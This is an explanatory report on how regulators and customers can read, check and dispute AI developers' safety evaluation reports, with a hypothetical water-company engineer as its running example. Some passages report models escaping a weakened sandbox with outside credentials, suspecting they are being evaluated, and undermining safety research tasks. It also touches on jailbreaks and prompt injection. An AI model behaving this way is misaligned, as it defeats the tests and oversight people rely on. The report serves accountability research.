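# Can regulators and customers contest AI safety evaluation reports?

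## The documents, their readers and what it means to contest them

An evaluation report is any document in which an AI developer or an outside tester describes safety tests of an AI model and explains what the results show. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish these reports when they release a model and use them to justify the release. Regulators and customers can take a report on trust or try to contest it. Contesting a report means raising a specific, reasoned objection to one of its claims and being able to get an answer or a correction.

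### From two pages to two hundred

The oldest of these documents is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by people at Google, proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one or two pages. It included sample cards for a model that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects toxic comments. A card listed the intended uses, the uses to avoid, and test results broken down by group, so that a buyer could see, for example, whether the smile detector made more mistakes with older faces. The intended readers included policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by one, who might "use information in the card to pursue remedies". The template also had a line for where to send questions or comments.

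By 2023 the form had begun to change. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from four developers and credits OpenAI's GPT-4 card with helping to establish the system card, a longer document covering a model's tests, safeguards and remaining risks as deployed. The GPT-4 card described the dangers OpenAI had found, what it had done about them, and why it released the model anyway. Later cards were longer and added scorecards and formal risk thresholds. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 in 2025 had 124 pages, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has 212. Google divides this material between two documents. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 14 pages in that system's model card and 217 in its safety and security report.

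The purpose changed along with the length. In the September card, Anthropic uses test results to judge whether the model crosses a threshold, then bases its release decision on that judgment. It judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It admits some uncertainty about this, and releases the general version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Publishing a smile detector did not require this kind of reasoning. Readers can dispute each step, though Samadi warns that length "can create its own opacity". As for the line about questions and comments, Anthropic's introduction directs anyone who wants to contact the company to its Support page.

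### What each document is for

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report on a separate schedule. A risk report is a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level, and Anthropic's cover all of its models at once. After a pilot in 2025, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February and another edition in August. The August section on misalignment (an AI system acting on aims its developer did not intend) lists eight numbered claims, followed by limitations. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Because the claims are numbered, critics can say exactly which one they doubt.

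*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case, a stricter kind of document, as an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it to make a yes-or-no decision. The system is assumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, and the objective has to be definite. In one of the paper's illustrations, a system is unacceptable if its yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. The paper also reports a standing criticism that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. Practitioners mostly consider them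 effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

All of these documents measure a model against the thresholds in the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer | With the model | Whether the model suits a given use |
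| System card | Developer, often with outside testers' results | With the release | Whether to release, and with which safeguards |
| Risk report | Developer | At intervals | Whether current safeguards are enough across all its models |
| Safety case | Developer, for someone else to review | Before a major decision | Whether to go ahead |
| Safety framework | Developer | As a standing policy | Which safeguards a capability calls for |

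A safety case comes before the decision to release a model, so an objection to it can still prevent the release. A system card is published with the model, when it is too late to prevent the release, but an objection can still lead to a correction, a change of safeguards or a different decision next time.

The labels are also looser than the table suggests. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), which uses "evaluation report" more narrowly for the record of a single inquiry, points out that one company's system card describes an assembled product while another's describes a family of models and the decision to release them. It recommends asking what object each claim is about. Some documents also rely on others. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, states that the model's safety approach is largely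 the one in two earlier cards, so a reader needs all three documents.

### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures the most a model can do. Anthropic uses one made up of multiple-choice virology questions, many of which depend on images. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Models often refuse such questions, which would make them look less able than they are, so Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and a low score after poor elicitation is weak evidence of safety. A high score is also limited evidence of danger, because answering questions about viruses is not the same as growing one. Anthropic concludes from this and other tests only that the model "may cross" the lower of its two weapons thresholds.

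A test of behaviour measures what a model does when it has a choice. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one such test. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

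That may be a large improvement, but the two 5.2 versions also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behaviour in the test unrepresentative. Anthropic says that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The 3.1% figure is therefore sound for the sandbox but less certain elsewhere.

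Safeguard tests examine the protections around a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model under two names. Fable has strong filters on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A capability test of Mythos therefore does not show whether Fable's filters hold. Testers check this by attacking the filters with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past them. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. Counting blocked requests is a poor substitute for these attacks, because the count can fall whether a filter is better aimed or weaker. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says that its safeguards are just as robust, but only attacks on the filters can confirm this.

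### Two readers

A regulator may have legal powers, in some places including the power to make developers publish, but it has little time because it must judge many developers. In the first days of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to compare the evidence from that week and found that laboratories often test different things. Even when two laboratories report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or settings, so a regulator comparing two equal scores may still not know whether the models are equally capable.

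A customer has a narrower decision to make, which is whether to buy or deploy this product for a particular purpose. Usually it can only enforce its contract or go elsewhere. The report may not describe the system the customer will run. The customer may connect the model to its own records, or let it send emails and change files, and no general card covers that arrangement. Even the unmodified product can involve more than one model. Fable 5.2's filters block most biology research tasks, and Anthropic then serves an answer from Opus 5, so a biology laboratory that subscribes to Fable would need to read the Opus 5 card as well.

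### Five steps, and one objection that fails at each

To contest a report, a reader has to obtain it, understand it, check it, object to a specific claim, and get an answer. Each of these steps can go wrong. Suppose a water company wants an AI assistant to plan maintenance, working unattended for days at a time. The developer claims in its system card that the assistant is "unlikely to exceed its permissions in normal use", because it did so in only 2% of 500 test scenarios. An engineer at the company suspects that each scenario lasted only a few minutes. She objects that a rate from short tasks does not support a claim about long ones.

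A reader may lack the facts she needs to form an objection. If the developer describes the test scenarios only in an annex that it shares with its outside testers, she cannot learn how long they lasted and has to guess. Real reports have such gaps. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its 2025 pilot risk report, but showed that text to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and asked whether the removals were appropriate.

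Suppose instead that the annex is public. The developer built every scenario to tempt the assistant into overstepping, but she may still misread the 2% as the share of ordinary jobs that go wrong and write a letter disputing a claim that nobody made. Specialists have trouble too. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews these documents, complained that Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon often gave him scores with "no way to tell what they meant". Readers can also miss what matters most. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that most coverage of the August 2026 risk report led on the misalignment rating and passed over a more serious disclosure in Section 4, which the article's headline describes. That ranking is the outlet's own judgement, but any journalist who read as far as Section 4 could have found the disclosure.

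The engineer can't find out whether the model does worse on long tasks just by reading the report. She would have to run the scenarios for three days instead of ten minutes. For that she would need the scenarios, the scoring rules, the exact version of the model, a budget, and terms of service that allow the experiment. Without them she can show that the evidence is thin, but not that the claim is false.

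Suppose she manages it and finds a rate of 9%. She now needs someone to send it to, but her contract names only a sales representative. The developer can also accept her 9% and keep its sentence, because "unlikely" has no number attached and "normal use" has no definition. An objection needs a claim definite enough to be wrong and a channel that obliges someone to deal with it. Public criticism doesn't provide that channel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, headed one part of his review "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", referring to Anthropic's treatment of the risk from automated research, but Anthropic was free to ignore him.

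The last failure is that the developer never replies, replies without answering, or answers too late. The support desk may only thank the engineer for her feedback, or a proper response may come four months later, when the developer has already replaced the model. This also happens to people with far more leverage than a water company. After a first letter to Anthropic about security incidents in August 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent another listing questions that the company had "failed to fully answer". One was which period and which models were covered by the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic had reviewed. The letters concerned incidents rather than an evaluation report, but even a legislator had to ask a precise question twice.

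Because the steps come in order, a failure at an early step hides any failures at later ones. If a developer receives no objections, its report may be sound, or nobody may have been able to examine it closely enough to dispute it.

### Substantive and nominal review

Few readers can check a report themselves, so most depend on an outside reviewer, a person or body not employed by the developer that examines the developer's evidence or argument. How much this helps depends on whether the review is substantive or nominal. A substantive review could have found the report wrong and, if it had, could have changed something. A nominal review is carried out and recorded but could not have changed the report or the decision.

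Suppose the water company's supplier engages two reviewers for the 2% claim. One gets the logs of all 500 scenarios a month before release, with a written promise that the developer will retest or reword the claim if the reviewer disagrees. The other gets the finished card the evening before release. Both conclude that the claim is sound, and the developer thanks both in the same sentence. Only the first review was substantive, even though it changed nothing. Agreement doesn't make a review nominal, and the second reviewer may have been honest. The reviews differ in what would have happened if the reviewer had found a fault, and the card doesn't include that information.

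According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. This establishes who tested the model and when, but not what they could have changed. An adverse finding is better evidence that a reviewer can contest a report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR had access to non-public material and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR could evidently fault the report, but whether its finding could change anything depended on what Anthropic was bound to do with it.

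## What evaluation reports disclose and leave out

METR had non-public material when it criticized Anthropic's argument, but most readers have only the published report. They can still learn a good deal from it if they first list what it states and omits about each test.

### Taking stock of a report

An inventory of what an evaluation report discloses can be short. It records which version of the model the testers used, and with what settings, tools and safeguards. It also records who the testers were, how much access and time they had, and how hard they tried to elicit the model's best performance. The last two items are the threshold the developer compares the result with and whether the developer is releasing the same system it tested. If the report omits any of this, "not stated" is a proper entry, and often the most useful one.

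The water company's engineer, for example, doubts that an AI assistant will stay within its permissions. Next to the developer's figure of 2%, she might note that the developer did the testing itself, on a late test version with no date, and that the report doesn't state the safeguards, the length of the scenarios or any threshold. These notes give her questions precise enough to send before she disputes anything in the report.

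Developers make mistakes in recording the version. Anthropic dated its card for Claude Mythos Preview 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. It removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that came from another model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also renamed a capability measure, because it had used its own variant of a public index and readers could have confused the two. Another correction brought the card into line with the latest report from Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation. Anyone quoting a card should therefore note the edition's date as well as the model's name.

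The tested system can also differ from the released one in ways that are easy to miss. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic mentions "some regressions" in how the models respond to users who talk about suicide and self-harm. It says it largely addressed these by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions its own chat product gives the model. A company that builds a counselling app on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume the model includes this fix.

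Elicitation is the hardest part of an evaluation for a reader to assess. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic elicit too little from their models, and disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much they are missing. A reader can look for the number of attempts the model had at each task, the tools it could use, and whether the testers had removed its refusals. If a developer claims that its model can't do something but reports none of these details, the reader has little evidence to examine.

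### The six features of an audit card

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) turns a fuller version of this inventory into a template. The researchers reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation and chose six features that a report should cover. They then scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers, published between October 2023 and February 2025. Each feature scored 2 if the report covered it comprehensively, 1 if minimally and 0 if not at all.

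| Feature | What the report should state | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | The system, the purpose of the test, and when the result goes out of date | 1.25 |
| Methodology | The procedure, and why it bears on the claim | 1.15 |
| Resource access | The level of access to the model, the safeguards in place, and the testers' time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
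| Process integrity | How the developer chose and paid the testers, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review mechanisms | Independent review, contact details and a way to get corrections | 1.10 |

The reports described the tests much better than the conditions in which they were run. Only seven of the 20 specified the testers' resources, and only three gave any detail on selection, contracts or conflicts of interest. Even those three mostly described arrangements with the people who supplied human scores for comparison, and said little about the testers. Outside testers were no more open about these matters, and all seven reports in the sample by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute scored zero on process integrity.

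Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a finding of no dangerous capability came from six weeks of testing an unrestricted model or two days of testing one that refused to answer the questions. None of the 20 reports gave criteria for when its results would no longer apply, such as after substantial further training of the model. Five offered the public a way to send feedback or corrections.

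The scores measure only how thorough the reporting is, so a report can get full marks for review mechanisms by stating that nobody reviewed it and justifying this. The sample also predates the 200-page cards of 2026, so the averages may understate how thorough current reports are. Four documents from Google DeepMind had overall averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that the gaps don't come from a settled policy on secrecy. Existing rules also did little to close the gaps. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, standards and company policies, and found that eight called for reports to cover process integrity and only two called for them to cover the testers' access.

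### Computing the gaps automatically

Scoring 20 reports by hand is slow. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes published benchmark results from a shared repository and identifies what information is missing. The system first matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then records exactly what each score measures and who published it. For example, it identifies a GPT-5 score labelled only "MATH" as accuracy on the advanced part of a subset called MATH-500, published by the firm Artificial Analysis.

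The system computes four signals from these records. Reproducibility flags a test if its record lacks a setting needed to rerun it. For most tests, it checks for the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, it also checks for the evaluation's plan and limits. Completeness is the share of 28 documentation fields that a benchmark's record fills. Provenance shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score. Comparability flags scores for the same model and benchmark that differ by more than 5% between reporters or set-ups.

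Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the scores, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to compare it with. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers reported none of the basic settings and the outsiders reported 16.6% of them on average.

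Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores in 51.9% of the groups differed by more than the threshold. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% and Arcadia Impact gave it 61.8%. Some of these disagreements may come from comparing scores for different models or benchmarks. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, and when Reuel and colleagues checked their name-matching, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. The 96.5% figure also depends on what the repository captured, and a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a system card could count as missing. Even if the figure were much lower, most published scores would still be hard to rerun.

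The system is also limited for readers of safety reports because it covers benchmark scores and may omit a developer's private tests, such as Anthropic's sandbox scenarios. Reporting on public safety benchmarks relies less on developers alone than reporting on other benchmarks does. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of it, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks that test agents.

The design also drew on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff, most of whom worked in North America. The paper gives the number of interviewees as 10 in some places and 12 in others. Nearly all the technical interviewees wanted enough detail to rerun a test. All the policy interviewees wanted to know who had produced a result, and they asked for clear takeaways because they had little time. The system therefore has two views of the same record. The research view lists the missing settings by name,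 while the summary view displays the sentence, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may treat a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, which they call "safetywashing". The score only counts filled fields, so a developer could document every setting of a badly designed test and score very well. The system therefore gives no grades or pass marks, though its makers admit they can't fully prevent the misreading.

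The EvalEval Coalition's guide for officials, *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, repeats the warning. It says the tool measures how auditable a claim is and does not replace an audit. But it goes too far in treating an undisclosed detail as "a claim intentionally not made". The paper itself acknowledges that an evaluator may simply not have recorded the information. It is better to ask the developer before assuming intent.

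### Nowhere to send the objection

A fully documented result is still hard to contest if nobody has to deal with objections. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *EvalCards*, a separate proposal with almost the same name. They tried to fill in a standard form for three models using public documents. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, reported safety as a single average of 80.6 across six datasets, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model was weak on toxicity, bias or something else. For Qwen3-4B-Base, from Alibaba, the researchers found no specific safety evaluations. For Gemini Flash 2.0, Google's release post mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave no concrete findings.

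None of the three older models had a structured procedure for disputing a published evaluation claim. Google's troubleshooting guidance, for example, sent users to a developer forum. Dhar and colleagues propose that each report link to a submission form and name the team responsible for answering. Developers would also publish their criteria and deadlines, and correct the report or test again when they confirm a finding. Three models are a small sample, and nobody has yet tested the format with readers. Still, the proposal goes further than Audit Cards, which requires contact details and a route for corrections but no deadline.

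### Simula's comparison of system cards

The 2026 system cards are far longer than the documents in those case studies, but they have some of the same faults. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a report by a centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the reporting and did not test the models. Customers couldn't have rerun the tests when Simula published the summary, because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order.

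Even with access to the models, outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods. Others need very large computing budgets, or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public interface. A regulator with enough money could pay for the computing, but it still couldn't repeat a scoring method it hasn't seen.

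Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It says Anthropic tells readers more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when test material gets into a model's training data and inflates its score. But Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some contamination details that its earlier cards included.

The more serious criticism concerns regressions, where a new model is worse than earlier ones. In results included in the card, the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula explains as working against attempts to test the model. The model also handled self-harm less well, and its defences had weakened against prompt injection, in which malicious inputs change what the model is trying to do. The researchers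 accept that the card discloses all this, but object that it gives the regressions little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. They call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

Readers can partly check Simula's criticism against the passage on self-harm. Anthropic opens its summary by stating that the models generally perform "similarly to our previous models", and mentions the regressions two sentences later. That is the order Simula describes, but anyone who finishes the paragraph will see the regressions. The factor of seven is harder to judge, because Simula's article doesn't give the two rates behind it. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would mean something quite different from a rise from 5% to 35%, so anyone objecting to Anthropic would need to quote the rates.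 The article includes no reply from Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether the company accepts the criticism.

### Transparency scores

Several groups grade companies on disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Most of the indicators cover topics other than safety tests, such as training data and energy use. The index found that companies publish many evaluation results but often describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

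The fall in the average is an imperfect measure of growing secrecy. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's website, the researchers changed the indicators that year and made several stricter. Fewer companies also took part: the share of those contacted that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%, and the researchers had to compile Anthropic's entry themselves. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

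The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives a different ranking. Seven experts graded the safety practices of nine companies, not including IBM. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got C+ for risk assessment. For information sharing, Anthropic got B+ and the other two got B-. Mistral and DeepSeek failed on risk assessment and got D- for information sharing. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its published grades are averages of the experts' judgements, and it keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

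An overall grade is little use to someone who wants to dispute a particular claim. The Future of Life Institute's working sheets are more helpful. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded no biological or chemical evaluations for DeepSeek R1 but more than ten for Claude 4 Opus, with human and AI scores for comparison and the page numbers in the system card.

Developers outside the best-known companies have often disclosed even less. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face in 2022. Only 15.4% had a section on evaluation, and 17.4% had one on limitations. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, fewer than half of the cards had either section.

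### Which omissions have a good reason

Some details are dangerous to publish. A prompt that defeats a safeguard would help people misuse the model, and a full description of a developer's internal monitoring would help an attacker avoid it. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and may want to keep test questions private so that future models aren't trained on them. One expert whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed attributed missing detail about testers to more ordinary causes, either a lack of time or a belief that the technical description was enough.

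Readers can judge an omission by asking what an attacker or competitor would gain from the missing detail, and whether the developer could publish a safer substitute.

| Missing detail | Possible reason | What the developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous test questions and answers | Misuse, or spoiling the test | The number and type of questions, the scoring rules and a harmless sample |
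| Prompts that defeated a safeguard | Misuse | The number of attempts, the hours spent and the success rate |
| How internal monitoring works | Security | What it should catch, and how often it failed in tests |
| Training data and methods | Trade secrets | How far the tests overlapped with the training data, and how the developer checked |
| Temperature, answer length and number of attempts | None that is obvious | The values themselves |
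| The testers' access, time, pay and conflicts of interest | The privacy of individuals | All of it, without personal names |

The two worst-documented features in the Audit Cards sample, resource access and process integrity, are in the last row, where withholding information is hard to justify. Withholding basic test settings is no easier to defend, since outside testers sometimes publish their own settings for the same models and benchmarks. Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding training methods, but companies disagree about how much of it they need. IBM disclosed six items that no other company in the transparency index did. Wan and colleagues conclude that such differences mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. IBM's example is weaker evidence against withholding information to prevent misuse, because its models don't raise the worst fears.

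A harder case is a safeguard that users don't know about. Simula reports that Anthropic added a background measure that lowers its models' performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes what may be the same thing, a set of countermeasures meant to stop Anthropic's rivals from using Fable 5 for advanced machine-learning work. Anthropic has a reason to hide exactly what triggers the measure, because a competitor who knew could work around it. But if users aren't told when it is active, an honest research team that gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is weak or held back. An outside tester can't tell either, and might report a capability as lower than it is.

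A developer can mark an omission, whatever the reason for it. Anthropic's September card links to a copy of the August risk report whose file name labels it as redacted. A reader of that copy knows that something is missing and can ask Anthropic why, or ask an outside reviewer whether the cut was fair. If a developer leaves out the length of its test scenarios without saying so, the water company's engineer has to notice the gap herself.

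## Testing whether readers understand a report

The water company's engineer can notice a gap in a report only if she understands the rest of it. Anyone can test whether readers understand a report by giving it to them and measuring what they learn from it. Researchers measure this in several ways, some of which reveal little about understanding.

### What each measure misses

The cheapest measure is a readability formula, which needs no readers at all. A common one, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, uses the length of sentences and words to estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

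grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The claim that the engineer disputes, written as a full sentence, is "The assistant is unlikely to exceed its permissions in normal use." It has 11 words and 19 syllables, so it scores about 9, which suits a reader aged 14 or 15. But the score doesn't measure how vague "unlikely" and "normal use" are. The formula also ignores word order, so "We found no evidence of harm" and "We found evidence of no harm" get the same score, though the second is a much stronger claim. For a safety report, a formula can do little more than help an editor find 60-word sentences.

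Plain wording still helps. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) propose rewriting technical descriptions for officials. They accept that a researcher would need more, but want policy readers to understand enough to ask follow-up questions. That is a better target than a school-grade reading level, because a tester can judge how good readers' questions are.

Another option is to ask readers how well they understood. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* asked clinicians this about several ways of explaining a model's predictions. On average, they agreed that the explanations improved their understanding, and they gave the highest ratings to attribution explanations, which show how much each input contributed. But the clinicians were judging their own understanding, and readers can misunderstand something without realizing it. A reader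 who mistakes the developer's 2% for the share of ordinary jobs that go wrong may feel that she has understood it perfectly. Ratings are still useful for finding the passages that readers know they found hard.

Factual questions avoid this problem because they have right answers. A tester might ask the engineer in what percentage of scenarios the assistant exceeded its permissions. With the report open, she mostly has to find the number. That takes some skill in a 212-page card, but she can copy out "2%" without knowing what it is a percentage of.

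Questions that require an inference are a closer test of what the engineer needs to do to raise an objection. Suppose the card gives the 2% in its main text, and a public annex states that each scenario lasted ten minutes. The tester asks what the results show about a job lasting three days. The engineer has to connect the two passages and see that the figure doesn't apply to a job that long. Such questions are hard to write well because a specialist may answer from general knowledge without reading the report, and specialists may disagree about the right answer.

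A tester can also ask readers to make a decision. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created a simulated market for AI products, some of them poor, and varied how much information buyers received. They then compared people's choices with those of an ideal buyer who draws the correct conclusions from whatever the seller discloses. This measures whether information changes what people do, which is what a regulator or customer cares about. The comparison works in a simulation because the researchers know which products are poor, but nobody knows this about a newly released model. Decisions also depend on more than comprehension. Two managers may both understand a 2% failure rate and choose differently because one can tolerate more risk, and someone who understands nothing will get a yes-or-no decision right half the time by tossing a coin. The tester therefore needs to ask readers for their reasons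 as well as their choices.

These questions don't show whether a reader would have noticed a problem without a prompt. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, set out to study this in engineers who prepare training data. Course slides by Mishra (2021) summarise a study of 23 engineers, some of whom received a datasheet, a document describing a dataset's origins and limits. All but one of the recipients opened it, and this group was more likely than the others to mention possible ethical problems while working. The sample is small and the summary is second-hand, but the method is good because engineers reading a real report also have to find problems without being told where to look.

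### The Impact Assessment Card study

The fullest experiment comparing short and long documents asked readers to make a decision and write it up as an email. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a one-page summary of an AI system's uses, benefits, risks, data and models. The card lists each risk beside the steps taken to reduce it, and gives a contact for reporting problems, which focus group participants had asked for. The researchers then compared the card with a fuller report on the same system.

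The study included 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the population by age, sex and race. Each person wrote two emails of 50 to 250 words, one using a card and the other using a report. The card and the report described different hypothetical supermarket systems. One system identified customers by their faces at the checkout, and the other read licence plates in the car park. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee to recommend the system or advise against it. Members of the public wrote to the company running the system to thank it or ask it to remove the system.

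| Group | Average time with report | Average time with card | Email quality with report (1 to 5) | Email quality with card (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| Compliance experts | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| Members of the public | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 1.91 | 2.92 |

Every group worked faster with the card and wrote better emails. Members of the public using the card outscored developers using the report. Participants' self-rated expertise made no measurable difference to the quality of the emails. All three groups found the card easier to use, and 58% of developers, 58% of compliance experts and 70% of the public preferred it.

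Two of the paper's authors marked the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They agreed 85% of the time and settled their disagreements in meetings with the wider team. They looked for an account of how people would use the system, a clear recommendation, risks, ways of reducing those risks, and clear writing. A mark of 3 required at least two risks and two ways of reducing them. A 4 required more than two of each, and a 5 required all the key risks or some new ones.

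An ethics committee would probably be glad to get emails like that, but the marking scheme had no criterion for factual accuracy, so an email could misstate what the document said and still score well. The card's layout also suited the scheme, because a participant who copied three rows from its table of risks had most of the material for a 4, while someone with the report had to pick the same points out of denser text. The results are good evidence that the card helps people find a document's main claims and organise them into an argument, but they don't show that anyone could tell whether those claims were true.

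The sample emails in the paper show the difference more clearly. In one that earned a 4, the writer opposes the licence-plate system. According to the published explanation of the mark, the email offers more than two ways of reducing the risks, but the writer names only two, physical shields and shorter storage of data, and dismisses both as expensive and not much help. The writer of the email that earned a 5 comes closer to a real objection, arguing that installing the "latest security patches" is not enough to protect biometric data that thieves want. She could make that argument from general knowledge of how data leaks happen. To object that a test was too short, or that the developer compared two models unfairly, she would have needed details of the evidence, and might also have needed to notice an error in the document. Planted faults, which also serve to measure reviewers, would have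 directly tested whether readers notice errors.

Some participants wanted more detail. One developer found the card so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture". People who argued against a system were less likely to prefer the card than people who argued for one, possibly because an objection needs more material than an endorsement, but the study doesn't establish the reason. Bogucka and colleagues say that cards can't replace detailed reports when someone needs full evidence for a claim of compliance.

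It is also unclear how far the result applies to system cards. Every group took less than ten minutes on average to read the document and write the email, even with the longer document. That is too little time to read a 212-page system card. A short summary might help readers of a system card much more than it helped these participants, or it might lead them to skip the pages that contain the problem.

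### Earlier studies of model cards

Researchers had been asking people about model cards for some years before this. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people in two rounds, first experts and then analysts who used machine-learning models at work without formal training in them. Participants thought aloud as they explored cards for a small language model that judges whether text is positive or negative. The researchers showed them a standard card and an interactive version that let readers type in their own sentences, upload their own data and see how the model performed on particular groups of examples.

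The ten experts doubted that the standard card would serve people unlike themselves. One policy researcher called it "fantastic for an engineer" but wasn't sure what the engineer's client would need. Another expert said people without training "don't necessarily know what they're looking out for or what questions to ask", and suggested nudges. A third thought even clear definitions would help little unless the card also explained why a result mattered. These experts were guessing about other readers. Still, the interactive card addresses a weakness of printed ones by letting a reader who doubts a claim immediately try her own example.

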